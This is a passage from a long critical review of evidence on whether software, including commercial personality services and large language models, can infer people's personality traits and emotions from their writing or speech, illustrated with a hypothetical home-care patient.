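The email study has its own weaknesses. Developers' emails are full of technical language, and some of the developers were not writing in their first language. Calefato and Lanubile also removed very common words before scoring. Standard lists of such words include "I" and "my", which word-counting tools like LIWC use as evidence. With only 50 people, chance can move a correlation by nearly 0.3 in either direction. Still, all five of IBM's correlations fell well below the advertised average of 0.33, which would be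 unlikely if the tool really worked that well.

Calefato and Lanubile's claim that the errors were far larger than in earlier work is misleading because it rests on figures from different scales. They measured errors on a scale from 1 to 5 and compared them with figures such as IBM's 0.12, which is on a scale from 0 to 1. After conversion to the 0 to 1 scale, IBM's average error on the emails was about 0.17. This is moderately worse than 0.12 and slightly worse than the 0.16 that would result from giving every developer the group's average.

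A third test found agreement on a different trait. *Inferring Big Five Personality Factors using Text Analysis*, a University of Texas at Arlington study, compared questionnaire results from 256 students with the scores that IBM's service and two others, Indico and Personality Recognizer, gave to their short essays. Most of the scores differed from the questionnaire results, but IBM's matched on extraversion and the other two matched on openness. The correlation for extraversion was close to zero in the video study and negative in the email study, so IBM's service did not measure any trait well in all three tests. If each service scored all five traits, there were 15 comparisons, and the few matches could be due to chance.

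The choice of tool can also reverse a research finding. Calefato and Lanubile repeated a study of GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to each other's code. Programmers who scored higher on conscientiousness were slightly more likely to have their changes accepted when IBM's tool produced the scores (an odds ratio of 1.05, where 1 means no difference), but less likely when LIWC did (0.77). Similarly, a care agency that switched vendors could see its patients' profiles change even if the patients had not.

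### Crystal and Humantic AI

An outsider can check a personality service's reliability with only a subscription, whereas checking its validity also requires questionnaire answers. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested the reliability of Crystal and Humantic AI, two services employers use to profile job applicants. They paid about $3,000 for access and ran the tests between November 2020 and September 2021 on the résumés and social media profiles of 94 graduate students.

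Both services return scores for DiSC, a workplace model with four styles (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness). Humantic AI also returns Big Five scores. The company behind DiSC warns against using it to screen applicants. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations across the scores each service returned. The usual minimum correlation for decisions about individuals is 0.90.

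| What changed between the two scores | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except that a month had passed | Identical | 0.96 to 0.998 |
| File format of the same résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.998 |
| A LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | -0.31 to 0.30 |
| The same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

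Both services gave consistent scores when they received exactly the same file again, which is the easiest test. Crystal's scores were less consistent when only the file format changed. When the résumé was a PDF instead of plain text, the steadiness score roughly doubled for two students, from about 30 to about 60, and roughly halved for two others.

Some of the low figures have partial explanations. People edit their LinkedIn profiles, so the text may have changed over the months, though a measure of a lasting trait should give similar scores despite such edits. The Humantic AI runs with and without the link were also four months apart. Humantic AI's LinkedIn comparison covers only 27 students, because Rhea and colleagues had to exclude everyone whose résumé mentioned LinkedIn.

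They had to do so because the audit found that when Humantic AI received a document containing an email address and a LinkedIn link, it permanently connected the two. It then returned the same personality for any document with that email address, even an otherwise blank page. In one case it connected an applicant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the applicant had listed as a reference. The team also changed the score for a LinkedIn profile by submitting a connected résumé that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". Care records often contain a relative's email address, so a service that worked like this could easily attach one person's profile to another person.

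The audit was small, all its subjects were technical students, and both products may have changed since 2021. It also did not test whether the scores matched any other measure of personality. But a score that depends on whether someone submits a résumé or a LinkedIn profile can't be a good measure of a trait, even if it correlates with other measures.

### Needs and values

The evidence for needs and values scores is thinner than for traits. The video, email and essay studies all tested only the Big Five.

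IBM's documentation did give a theoretical basis for both the needs and the values scores. *Mark Zuckerberg personality insights*, a blog post by winstonjay about trying out the service, quotes the 2017 version. For needs, it cited marketing books, including one called *Brands Laid Bare*. For values, it cited the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Researchers have validated his model of basic human values in more than twenty countries, which supports the idea that people differ in these values and that a questionnaire can measure the differences, but doesn't show that software can detect them in someone's emails. An obvious test would be to give people a values questionnaire and see whether their answers correlate with the scores from their text.

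Norman and colleagues' study of veterans' writing, described earlier for its implausibly large trait changes, also used needs and values scores. Among the nine combat veterans, the score for "closeness" rose by 2.23 standard deviations over the programme, "helping others" rose by 2.06 and "tradition" fell by 1.54. Among the six women in the other group, "love" rose by 1.58. The team, which included IBM staff, took these changes as a sign that the programme worked.

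As with the traits, a change of topic could explain these shifts. The organisers told new participants that they would be helping others in their group, and the participants then discussed their experiences with each other online. By the end they would naturally write more about other people and helping them.

Norman and colleagues had little to check the scores against. So few participants completed the questionnaires on post-traumatic stress, wellbeing and coping that the team compared the results only informally, and none of the questionnaires measured needs or values. Norman and colleagues state that earlier validity studies had shown that such tools reliably predict needs and values, but they cite IBM's own material on the product for this.

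Needs scores are still used, although the IBM service that made them popular has closed. Audiense's *How is the Personality tab calculated?*, a help page for marketers, explains its needs scores using the twelve needs in IBM's model.

### A current tool on diet patients

Scaled Insights, a company based at the University of Leeds, sells what it calls "behavioural AI". Its tool returns 113 scores from a sample of someone's writing, including scores for the Big Five, values, needs and thinking styles. *Is personality associated with the lived experience of the NHS England* (Flint, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) applied the tool to patients with type 2 diabetes on a low-calorie diet programme run by England's health service. The paper lists the company among its affiliations.

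The text came from answers to open survey questions, such as why the patient had joined the programme and what success would look like. Of the 184 people who completed the survey, 76 wrote enough to meet the tool's 100-word threshold. These 76 wrote 338 words on average, so the tool produced one score for every three words.

Symanto, a competing company, tells customers that reliable prediction of the Big Five requires texts of more than 3,500 words. That is 35 times the Scaled Insights threshold and about ten times what the average patient wrote. Vendors' methods may differ in how much text they need, but a gap this large needs evidence to explain it. The diet study couldn't provide any, because the patients did not take a personality questionnaire.

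Flint and colleagues instead used an algorithm to sort the patients into three clusters, which they named "Disciplined Achievers", "Emotionally Reactive" and "Balanced Organisers". They report that the clusters differed significantly on traits such as anxiety and self-discipline. Some difference was inevitable, because the algorithm formed the clusters from those same scores, and it would find clusters even if the scores were mostly noise.

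A better test is to compare the clusters on measures that the tool did not produce. Flint and colleagues did this for wellbeing, pain, motivation, physical activity, emotional eating and use of diet products, and report no significant differences. They suggest that the sample may have been too small to detect any.

But the published figures don't fit that conclusion. Patients in the "Emotionally Reactive" cluster had an average pain score of 8.0 out of 10, compared with 2.7 and 3.6 in the other two, with standard deviations of around 2. The paper gives a p-value of 0.23, which would mean that chance could easily produce differences this large. Recalculating the test from the printed averages, standard deviations and group sizes gives a p-value far below 0.001. Either the averages or the tests must contain an error.

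If the averages are right, the tool gave its highest neuroticism scores to a group of people in severe pain. Perhaps pain makes people anxious, or perhaps the tool scores talk of pain as a personality trait, as the invented formula did earlier. This would be serious for patients, because a nurse reading "emotionally reactive" in a patient's record would have no way to tell which explanation was right.

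Another study with the same tool tried to predict behaviour. Cardenas Canto, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Does personality matter*, tested whether its scores could help choose between ways of encouraging health workers to open online learning materials, and concluded that they could. That might make the scores useful for recommending courses, but it doesn't establish that a score named "neuroticism" measures neuroticism. As support for the tool itself, the article cites earlier studies led by Flint that had used it.

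### What other vendors publish

The companies that advertise themselves as alternatives to IBM make large claims about accuracy on their websites, with little detail.

Humantic AI says it has the "Highest accuracy in the category". In a comparison table, it rates its own prediction accuracy "Very High" and IBM's "High", but gives no numbers. As evidence, it cites a magazine article and a paper by an organisational psychologist, which it describes as showing higher correlations with observed behaviour than IBM's published results. The stability audit gives reason for caution, because if scores change with the type of input, strong correlations for one type are little evidence of accuracy for another.

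Crystal supports its accuracy claims with ratings from users, who read their own profile or that of someone they know and rate how accurate it is. But people are poor judges of a profile's accuracy. In a study published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same vague personality description, and most rated it as a very good account of themselves. A high rating may therefore reflect only that a profile is pleasant and hard to dispute. A better test would show people their own profile and a stranger's, and ask them to pick out their own.

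Symanto is unusually open about how much text its Big Five product needs, and it acknowledges that the way personality shows in language may depend on age, gender and culture. But it also sells Psychographics, which it calls accurate on texts of 5 to 10 words. This product returns the writer's "current needs", emotionality and style of communication, and the company labels it with the initials of the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. Symanto defends using such short texts on the grounds that these characteristics change with the situation, so they are closer to states than to traits. Even so, an eight-word text such as "Please tell me who is coming on Friday" seems to offer little basis for inferring any need beyond the information requested.

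Some researchers have replaced these services with general language models. *Probing Public Perceptions of Antidepressants on Social Media* used OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 to score patients' individual comments about their medication from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five. This is cheap, and the prompts are public, so other researchers can at least inspect the method. But single comments are usually short, and in the interview study described earlier, a small OpenAI model's scores from 100 words were almost unrelated to people's own answers.

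## How much does language reveal about personality?

The average correlation of 0.33 that IBM advertised was ordinary for its time. *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?* (Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues, 2021) pooled 23 studies that compared computer analysis of people's writing with Big Five questionnaires, and found correlations from 0.26 for agreeableness and neuroticism to 0.30 for openness.

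The correlations behind those averages vary very widely. For openness, the correlation was 0.78 in a study of 376 people and 0.02 in one of 3,731. The largest study, with nearly 72,000 people, had correlations between 0.31 and 0.42, depending on the trait. Four studies that trained a prediction model did about twice as well as the rest, but the 0.78 result probably came from one of the four. Conference papers also reported much higher correlations than journal articles (0.50 against 0.25 for openness), which is a reason to trust the lower figures more.

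Moreno and colleagues point out that even different questionnaires for the same trait often correlate at less than 0.50, which isn't far above the software's 0.28. But a correlation of 0.50 accounts for 25% of the variation in scores, and one of 0.28 for only about 8%.

A larger meta-analysis, *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (2022), covers only LIWC's word categories, in 31 samples with 85,724 people. The strongest correlations between a single word category and a self-reported trait ranged from 0.08 to 0.14. All 52 categories together accounted for 5.1% of the variation in self-reports, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23.

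The results were very different for observers' ratings, where the strongest correlations were 0.18 to 0.39 and the word categories accounted for 38.5% of the variation. This is probably because observers often judge a person from the same text or recording that the software analyses, so the software counts the words that formed their impression. Only 20 of the 260 pairings of a trait with a word category held for both self-reports and observers' ratings. A match between a tool's score and a nurse's impression of a patient's messages is therefore weak evidence that either is right about the patient.

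### Two conflicting results from language models

General language models reached the same level without training on questionnaire results. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two long-superseded OpenAI models, 200 Facebook posts from each of 1,000 adults. The models' scores correlated at about 0.3 with the adults' scores on a 100-item questionnaire.

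*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, March 2026) reported better results. Seven commercial models scored transcripts of recordings in which people said whatever was on their minds or kept short daily video diaries. The scores' agreement with self-reports was about as high as, or higher than, several benchmarks from earlier research, including the agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by others who know them. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, including whether people had received a diagnosis or sought treatment.

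The headline claim in the University of Michigan's press release *Say what's on your mind* goes further than the study supports. The release suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but later acknowledges that the study did not test the models against the judgments of friends or family. The two samples together had only a little over 160 people.

*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that did compare a language model directly with human judges. Derner and colleagues (2024) collected four letters of about 200 words from each of 155 Czech participants, and both the participants' partners and outside raters predicted their personality better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 is an old model, and cover letters and complaints are odd texts to judge personality from, so the study doesn't refute the 2026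 result, but it is closer to the comparison that the press release implies.

In a follow-up on mental health, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) used six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, to score the video diaries of 108 people for five broad kinds of psychological problem. Participants also completed a daily questionnaire on the same problems. Across people, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.42 on average, ranging from 0.32 to 0.61. The highest correlation was for negative affectivity, a tendency to distress that resembles neuroticism. The models' scores for all five problems were also related to ratings that trainee clinical psychologists made after interviewing the participants.

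The correlation of 0.42 comes from a sample of 108 people, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.56 given sampling error alone. Two features of the study probably also raised the estimate. Ringwald and colleagues recruited people so that about half had a history of mental health treatment, and correlations tend to be higher when people differ more. Their statistical model also estimates the correlation between people's underlying averages, which is usually higher than the correlation between the raw scores a nurse would see.

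Zhu and colleagues got nearly the opposite result from their life interviews. Of the 555 adults they recruited, 518 had complete questionnaires. The journal version of the study adds the newer GPT-5 mini to the three models described earlier. The highest correlation between any model's score for a questionnaire item and people's answers was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". For "is outgoing, sociable", every model's correlation was negative.

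The models did little better at sorting people into low, moderate and high groups on each trait, choosing the right group 23% to 49% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.11. Some of the higher figures mean little. For example, one model was never more than one group away from the correct answer on three traits, but a program that always answered "moderate" would do equally well, because the other two groups are both next to it.

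Three more studies help explain why the results differ so much. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, scored student essays and tweets. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, used two years of Facebook posts by Italians. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had a chatbot ask people about their lives and a second model score the conversations. The table shows only zero-shot results.

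| Study | Text | Models | People | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Facebook posts | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 1,000 | About 0.3 |
| Piastra and Catellani | Essays, tweets | GPT-4o | 2,347 and 294 | 0.29 at best |
| Marengo and colleagues | Facebook posts | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,214 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Zhu and colleagues (2025) | Interviews | GPT-5 mini and three others | 518 | 0.25 at best |
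| Ringwald and colleagues (mental health) | Video diaries | GPT-5 and five others | 108 | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Matšenas and colleagues | Guided chats | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 0.38 to 0.58 |

### Which questions people answer

Zhu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words from their transcripts. Their software's standard list of such words includes "not", so "I am not outgoing" becomes "outgoing". This does not seem to explain the poor result, because the best correlation was even lower, at 0.16, in their 2026 follow-up, where GPT-5 mini received the same interviews in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions left in.

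Another explanation in the follow-up is that the diarists in the study by Wright and colleagues could talk freely, while the interviews followed a script. This is only partly convincing, because the diarists also had a set task. They had to describe the day's most significant event, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. The interviews covered similar topics, such as the previous day, a frightening event and ways of coping.

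However, each interview captured a single occasion. One participant had just finished a week full of recruitment events and group activities. The model rated this person's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but the person's own answers came to 2.0. The rating reflected a busy week rather than a sociable temperament, a confusion of state and trait that also affected the study of veterans' writing.

How much a person's writing reveals about a trait depends partly on the question they are asked. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) compared generic writing prompts with prompts designed to draw out a particular trait. Scores from the trait-specific prompts agreed better with self-reports because the answers contained more information about the trait.

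Di Cursi and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of 600 Americans who chatted with GPT-4. When the chatbot's role was to assess personality, its scores correlated with questionnaire scores at about 0.45 on average. Its scores were least accurate when it acted as a neutral assistant.

The guided chats in the table had the highest average correlation and asked the most direct questions. One of the four extraversion questions asked whether the person would prefer solitude or a phone call with a friend at the end of a tiring day. Answering that is more or less completing a questionnaire item in your own words. The chats may be a pleasant replacement for a questionnaire, but they are poor evidence that software can infer personality from ordinary language. Only 33 people took part, so the true value of the highest correlation, 0.58, could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

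Messages to a care agency are most like those in the neutral assistant condition. A patient who asks when her nurse is coming has no reason to mention whether she prefers company or solitude.

### How much text, and from how many days

The amount of text can't explain why the diary and interview results conflict, because the diarists supplied less of it. They spoke about 120 words a day and recorded 15 diaries on average, or about 1,800 words each, while the interviews averaged 2,955 words.

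Personality is harder to infer from very short texts. In Zhu and colleagues' test of shortened interviews, the correlations for most traits were below 0.06 at 100 words, and the highest were about 0.22 at 1,000 words. Piastra and Catellani found that correlations fell towards zero as they removed tweets. The two meta-analyses differ on the effect of length. *The kernel of truth* reports stronger links in longer texts, while Moreno and colleagues found no significant effect across the studies they pooled, which also differed in many other ways.

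Spreading the text over many days may help more than adding words. Each day's score reflects the person's temperament plus whatever happened that day, and averaging reduces the effect of the day. The size of the gain depends on how strongly the scores correlate with each other:

Correlation of the average = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ))

Here r is the correlation of a single score with the questionnaire, k is the number of scores averaged, and ρ is the typical correlation between two of the scores. If r is 0.20 and ρ is only 0.2, averaging scores from 15 days doubles the correlation with the questionnaire to 0.40.

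Averaging across models helps less because models that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes. Wright and colleagues found that the average of all seven models agreed best with self-reports, but the gain from such averaging is limited. In the study by Marengo and colleagues, GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings, averaged over two years of posts, correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, far more closely than either did with people's own answers. By the same formula, if the correlation between models (ρ) is 0.7, averaging seven models raises a correlation with self-reports from 0.20 to only 0.23.

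The Facebook results also show that extra days of text can help only to a limited extent. The Italian users' posts covered 24 months, and the best correlation was still only 0.31. However, people write posts for an audience, and many posts just share something. A diary in which someone describes how they behaved and felt probably contains more information about their personality per day.

### Instructions and questionnaires

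In the diary studies, Ringwald and colleagues also gave the models an unusual instruction, to respond as if they were the participant. Zhu and colleagues instead asked for a psychologist's judgment. Responding as the participant may have helped, but changes in wording have had small or mixed effects in other studies. When Piastra and Catellani added questionnaire items, adjective lists and definitions of the traits, the results barely changed.

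Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four small open models on yes-or-no judgments about each trait, and no combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable. Describing the traits in detail made the models more likely to answer that a trait was present. In the simple prompt, however, the researchers told the models to evaluate the content of the text and not the person, which is a somewhat different task.

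The short questionnaire that Zhu and colleagues used explains only a small part of the gap. It had two items per trait, and its internal consistency, a measure of reliability, ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Random error in a questionnaire lowers any correlation with it. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates what it would be with an error-free questionnaire. For conscientiousness, this raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30. Peters and Matz also got about 0.3, using a questionnaire with 100 items.

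The interview participants' answers also look strange. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 2.63 for agreeableness and 2.74 for conscientiousness. The Twitter users in IBM's research averaged about 3.9 and 3.4, and people usually place themselves above the midpoint on both traits. If one of the five studies that supplied the interviews had scored some items in the opposite direction, the error would lower the zero-shot correlations and make the models seem to overestimate people. This is speculation, but for some traits the models put nearly 300 more of the 518 participants in the "high" group than the questionnaire did.

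The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that people used the diaries to report how they had behaved and felt over two weeks or more, while the interviews covered only one occasion and their questionnaire scores may have been unreliable. Chance could also have contributed, because the samples were small.

The newest models in these studies date from 2025. Current models may well extract more from the same text, but they can't recover information that the text doesn't contain. GPT-5 mini did no better on the interviews than the older GPT-4.1 mini.

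### Training a model on people's answers

Of the methods Chawota and colleagues compared, zero-shot scoring agreed least with self-reports and fine-tuned models agreed most. In a 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues found a large difference between the two.

| Trait | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, first run | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | -0.03 | -0.09 | -0.14 |
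| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Extraversion | -0.09 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | -0.03 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The figures for conscientiousness and agreeableness would be remarkable if they held up elsewhere. But the test set had only about 104 people, and the model may partly have learned to tell the five groups of participants apart, as suggested earlier. A simpler regression model in the same study adds to that suspicion, because its score for conscientiousness fell from 0.58 with 82 training cases to 0.48 with all 414. A model should need many examples to learn how conscientious people talk, but only a few to recognise members of a group such as firefighters. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the score fell because they didn't adjust the model's settings as the training set grew. A test on people from a sixth group would help to show whether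 the models had learned more than group differences.

Chawota and colleagues also trained models to predict direct evaluations of people's writing, instead of the writers' answers about themselves, and the average correlation was 0.83. Like the word-counting results for observers, this suggests that software can closely reproduce what a reader would conclude from a text. The harder problem is that a text often gives readers the wrong idea of its author, or at least a different one from the author's own.

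### Confidence scores and influential words

Piastra and Catellani asked GPT-4o for a confidence value between 0 and 1 with every score, and these values were a poor guide to accuracy. On the essays, its confidence was highest when it rated a trait as strongly present, but those ratings were less accurate than the others. On the tweets, its confidence fell somewhat as the researchers removed text, but stayed fairly high even where the correlation had dropped to almost zero. A care agency that discarded only low-confidence profiles would therefore keep many worthless ones.

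Another safeguard is to check which words a score depends on. Saeteros and colleagues did this for their fine-tuned models with Integrated Gradients. This technique starts from a blank version of the text, moves in small steps towards the real one, and adds up how much each word raises or lowers the model's output at each step. They conclude that the most influential words fitted the theory behind each Big Five trait. They had predicted this, but also that a few words would not fit, which makes the prediction hard to disprove.

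When the words a model links to a trait make sense, this suggests that the model has learned more than quirks of the dataset, but its score for a particular person may still be wrong. "Worried" fits the theory of neuroticism, for example, but a patient may use it because her nurse is an hour late.

### What the best correlation means for one patient

The hypothetical patient's profile put her at the 88th percentile for neuroticism. How informative that percentile is depends on how strongly the tool's scores correlate with questionnaire scores. The table is based on the assumptions that both sets of scores are normally distributed and that the tool works as well for her as it did in the study.

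| Correlation | Source of the figure | Best guess for her questionnaire percentile | Range with an 80% chance of being right | Chance that she is in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Interviews, zero-shot, best trait | 62nd | 17th to 94th | 29% |
| 0.42 | Diaries, average; also fine-tuned neuroticism | 69th | 25th to 95th | 35% |
| 0.61 | Diaries, negative affectivity | 76th | 38th to 96th | 44% |
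| 0.72 | Interviews, fine-tuned conscientiousness | 80th | 48th to 96th | 50% |

A person picked at random has a 20% chance of being in the top fifth, so all four tools provide some information. But a nurse who treated the patient as highly neurotic, meaning in the top fifth, would be wrong about half the time even with a correlation of 0.72, and about two times in three with the 0.42 that fine-tuning achieved for neuroticism itself.

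These correlations also measure only how well software predicts people's answers to a questionnaire. A patient who can answer can complete the ten-item version in a couple of minutes, giving her nurse her actual answers instead of a prediction. Inference could be more useful when a patient can't complete a questionnaire, for example because of dementia, but then there is no self-report to check the scores against.

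## Can software tell what a person is feeling?

The hypothetical patient's profile also included the label "sad" for Friday's phone call. A mood should be easier to check than a trait, because researchers can ask people how they feel within minutes of recording them. Several teams have done this, and their results depend heavily on whether people were talking about their feelings.

### Expressed, perceived and reported emotion

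Suppose the agency worker asks the patient how she is, and she answers, "I'm fine, don't trouble yourself." Software could estimate any of three things. The results in the table are invented.

| Target | How researchers measure it | Possible result for her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed emotion: what the words convey | Analysing the wording, for example by counting emotion words | Mixed, if "fine" counts as positive and "trouble" as negative |
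| Perceived emotion: what other people read or hear in them | Asking annotators for labels | Three choose "neutral", one "annoyed" and one "sad" |
| Reported emotion: what she tells a researcher she feels | Asking her at the time | "Quite a bit" sad |

None of these is exactly the emotion she feels. Her own report comes closest, but she may answer "not at all" because she doesn't want to trouble the researcher, just as she doesn't want to trouble the agency. Researchers still use self-report as the standard for felt emotion because only the person feeling it has direct access to it.

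The emotion that annotators perceive is easily mistaken for the emotion a patient feels. Annotators record what they perceive, a vendor sells the classifier trained on their labels as a detector of emotion in text, and a nurse who sees "sad" on her screen takes it as a fact about the patient. The vendor and the nurse each make a stronger claim than the one before, without any new evidence.

### IBM's Tone Analyzer and its successor

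IBM's documentation for Tone Analyzer was fairly careful to describe how text came across to readers. According to IBM, a score above 0.75 meant that readers were highly likely to perceive the tone in the text, and customers could use the service to check their own writing.

However, there was little evidence behind the scores. *Emotional tones in scientific writing* (Steffens, Langerhuizen and colleagues, 2020) reports that IBM trained the service on 96,000 customer-service conversations from Twitter, which five annotators had rated. IBM described the service's accuracy against benchmark data as high, but Steffens and colleagues found no published reliability figure. Customers therefore couldn't tell how often the annotators agreed with each other or how often the software agreed with them.

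Steffens and colleagues used the service to look for signs of commercial bias in orthopaedic journals. It detected sadness in 140 of 276 discussion sections and joy in 98. The detected sadness presumably did not reflect how the surgeons felt. Words such as "pain", "loss" and "failure" may well signal sadness in a complaint to an airline, but they are routine in articles about hip implants and in messages from home care patients.

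Some users made the mismatch worse by altering the text before analysis. In *The Effect of Monetary Incentives on Health Care Social Media Content*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2023) removed very common words from 2,000 health-related posts and reduced the remaining words to their stems before running Tone Analyzer. As in Zhu and colleagues' interviews, this probably removed "not", so "I am not scared" could reach the service as "scare".

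IBM stopped customers from creating new instances of Tone Analyzer on 24 February 2022 and ended the service on 24 February 2023, according to IBM's notice. BMC, which had built the service into its own software platform, gives the same end date. IBM suggested that customers move to Natural Language Understanding, which it had also offered to users of Personality Insights. IBM's *Release notes* describe a tone feature, added to the product in December 2021, that detects seven tones in English and French: excited, frustrated, impolite, polite, sad, satisfied and sympathetic. Tone Analyzer used the same tones for customer-service chats. The tone feature doesn't detect fear, but a separate emotion feature does.

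In *Natural Language Understanding to Assess Oral Health‐Related Quality of Life*, Anweigi, Ben Naceur and colleagues (2025) tried the successor on interviews with ten dental patients aged 16 to 25, all born without some of their teeth. The service scored each interview for sentiment, from -1 to 1, and for sadness, joy, fear, disgust and anger. Eight of the ten interviews scored negative overall. The researchers conclude that the service effectively identified patients' emotional responses.

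Neither of their two checks compared the emotion scores with what patients said they had felt. The first compared the main themes with an earlier analysis of the same interviews by human researchers, and both included worries about appearance and frustration with long waits. The second compared overall sentiment with a questionnaire on how much dental problems affected the patients' lives. The correlation was -0.20, in the expected direction, but with ten people the true value could be anywhere from about -0.7 to 0.5.

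The emotion scores also followed the interviewer's questions closely. Anger was highest when patients answered a question about problems with their dental work, and joy was highest when they described how the work had met their expectations. This is reassuring for finding out what patients complain about, but a calm patient who describes a botched filling would probably also get a high anger score.

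Gliwska, Barańska and colleagues (2023) used a word list to score the intensity of five emotions in notes on how 50 Polish cancer patients perceived their bodies. An interviewer wrote down the patients' answers, so the words may not have been entirely the patients' own, although the patients confirmed the notes. A psychologist read the notes to check the software's judgments about topics such as self-esteem. Checking the emotion scores would also have required asking the patients how happy, sad, angry, afraid or disgusted they felt.

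### Word counts and everyday moods

Counting emotion words is a poor way to measure how people feel. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared how often 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users used positive and negative words in their posts with a separate measure of their emotions. The correlations were only 0.1 to 0.2.

Those figures compare one person with another. A care agency that wants to know whether a patient is sadder than she was last week needs a score that rises and falls with her own mood. Testing whether a score does this requires repeated mood reports from each person, which researchers usually collect by prompting people on their phones several times a day.

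Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window...*, combined four such studies, with 311 young adults in total. People's reports of how they felt and the emotion words in their Facebook posts did not predict each other. But when human judges rated how emotional the same posts were, their ratings consistently predicted how the writers felt. The posts therefore contained information about feelings that the word counts missed. The result also supports annotators' labels, because it shows that perceived emotion is at least partly a guide to felt emotion.

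Speech gave a similar result. In *The Language of Well-Being* (Sun, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020), 185 students wore a small device that recorded snatches of their everyday conversation. They also rated their emotions four times a day for a week, which gave 1,579 observations. LIWC's scores for positive and negative emotion words had no significant relationship with these ratings. The scores might capture some aspect of emotion that self-reports miss, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but a vendor still can't present them as a measure of how a person says she feels.

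### Recordings about feelings

Two later studies got better results by asking people to talk about their mood.

For *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (2022), Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues asked Dutch-speaking young adults to rate their emotions ten times a day for two weeks. After each rating, participants could record about a minute of speech on what they had done and how it had made them feel. An app also logged what they typed on their phones and how they typed it. The analysis compared each person's recordings and messages with others from the same person.

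In the 1,015 recordings, the significant correlations between LIWC's word categories and reported emotions ranged from 0.11 to 0.25, ignoring the sign. Words predicted happiness best, accounting for about 10% of its variation. Typed text was much less informative, with significant correlations between 0.05 and 0.10, and it accounted for at most about 1% of the variation in any emotion. A patient's messages to her care agency resemble the typed text more than the recordings, so these results suggest that software would predict her emotions poorly from them.

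*Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger set of 12,285 recordings from 934 students at the University of Texas. Three times a day, the students rated how content, sad and energetic they felt, then described their situation, thoughts and feelings aloud for an average of 25 seconds. Koch and colleagues trained models on data from some students and tested them on data from others. The models' predictions correlated with the students' ratings at 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for energy and 0.24 for sadness.

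| Study | People | Material | Comparison | Correlation with reported emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words* | 963 | Social media posts | Between people | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Kross and colleagues | 311 | Facebook posts | Within each person | No relationship for word counts |
| Sun and colleagues | 185 | Everyday conversation | Within each person | Not significant for emotion words |
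| Carlier and colleagues | 59 | Typed text | Within each person | 0.05 to 0.10 where significant |
| Carlier and colleagues | 51 | Recordings about feelings | Within each person | 0.11 to 0.25 where significant |
| Koch and colleagues | 934 | Recordings about feelings | New people, all recordings together | 0.24 to 0.37 |

Sun's and Carlier's teams both used LIWC and looked at changes within a person, but they got different results, most likely because only Carlier's participants had been asked how they felt. Similarly, personality scores were more accurate when people answered questions designed to bring out a trait.

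Software can pick up something about people's feelings even when they don't name an emotion. When Koch and colleagues masked words such as "happy" and "angry" in the transcripts, the correlations for their best text-based models fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. In their study, students who used words such as "hope" and "wish" tended to be slightly less content, and those who used health words such as "sick" and "medication" tended to have less energy. A home care patient has to mention her medication whatever her mood, so a model trained on students could easily misread her.

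The mood reports were also imprecise because each came from a single question, so the true link between what the students said and how they felt may be somewhat stronger. Even so, the correlation for sadness, the label in the patient's profile, is low at 0.24. By the formula used earlier for personality scores, software with that correlation would correctly judge whether sadness was above or below the median about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

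### Acted and natural speech

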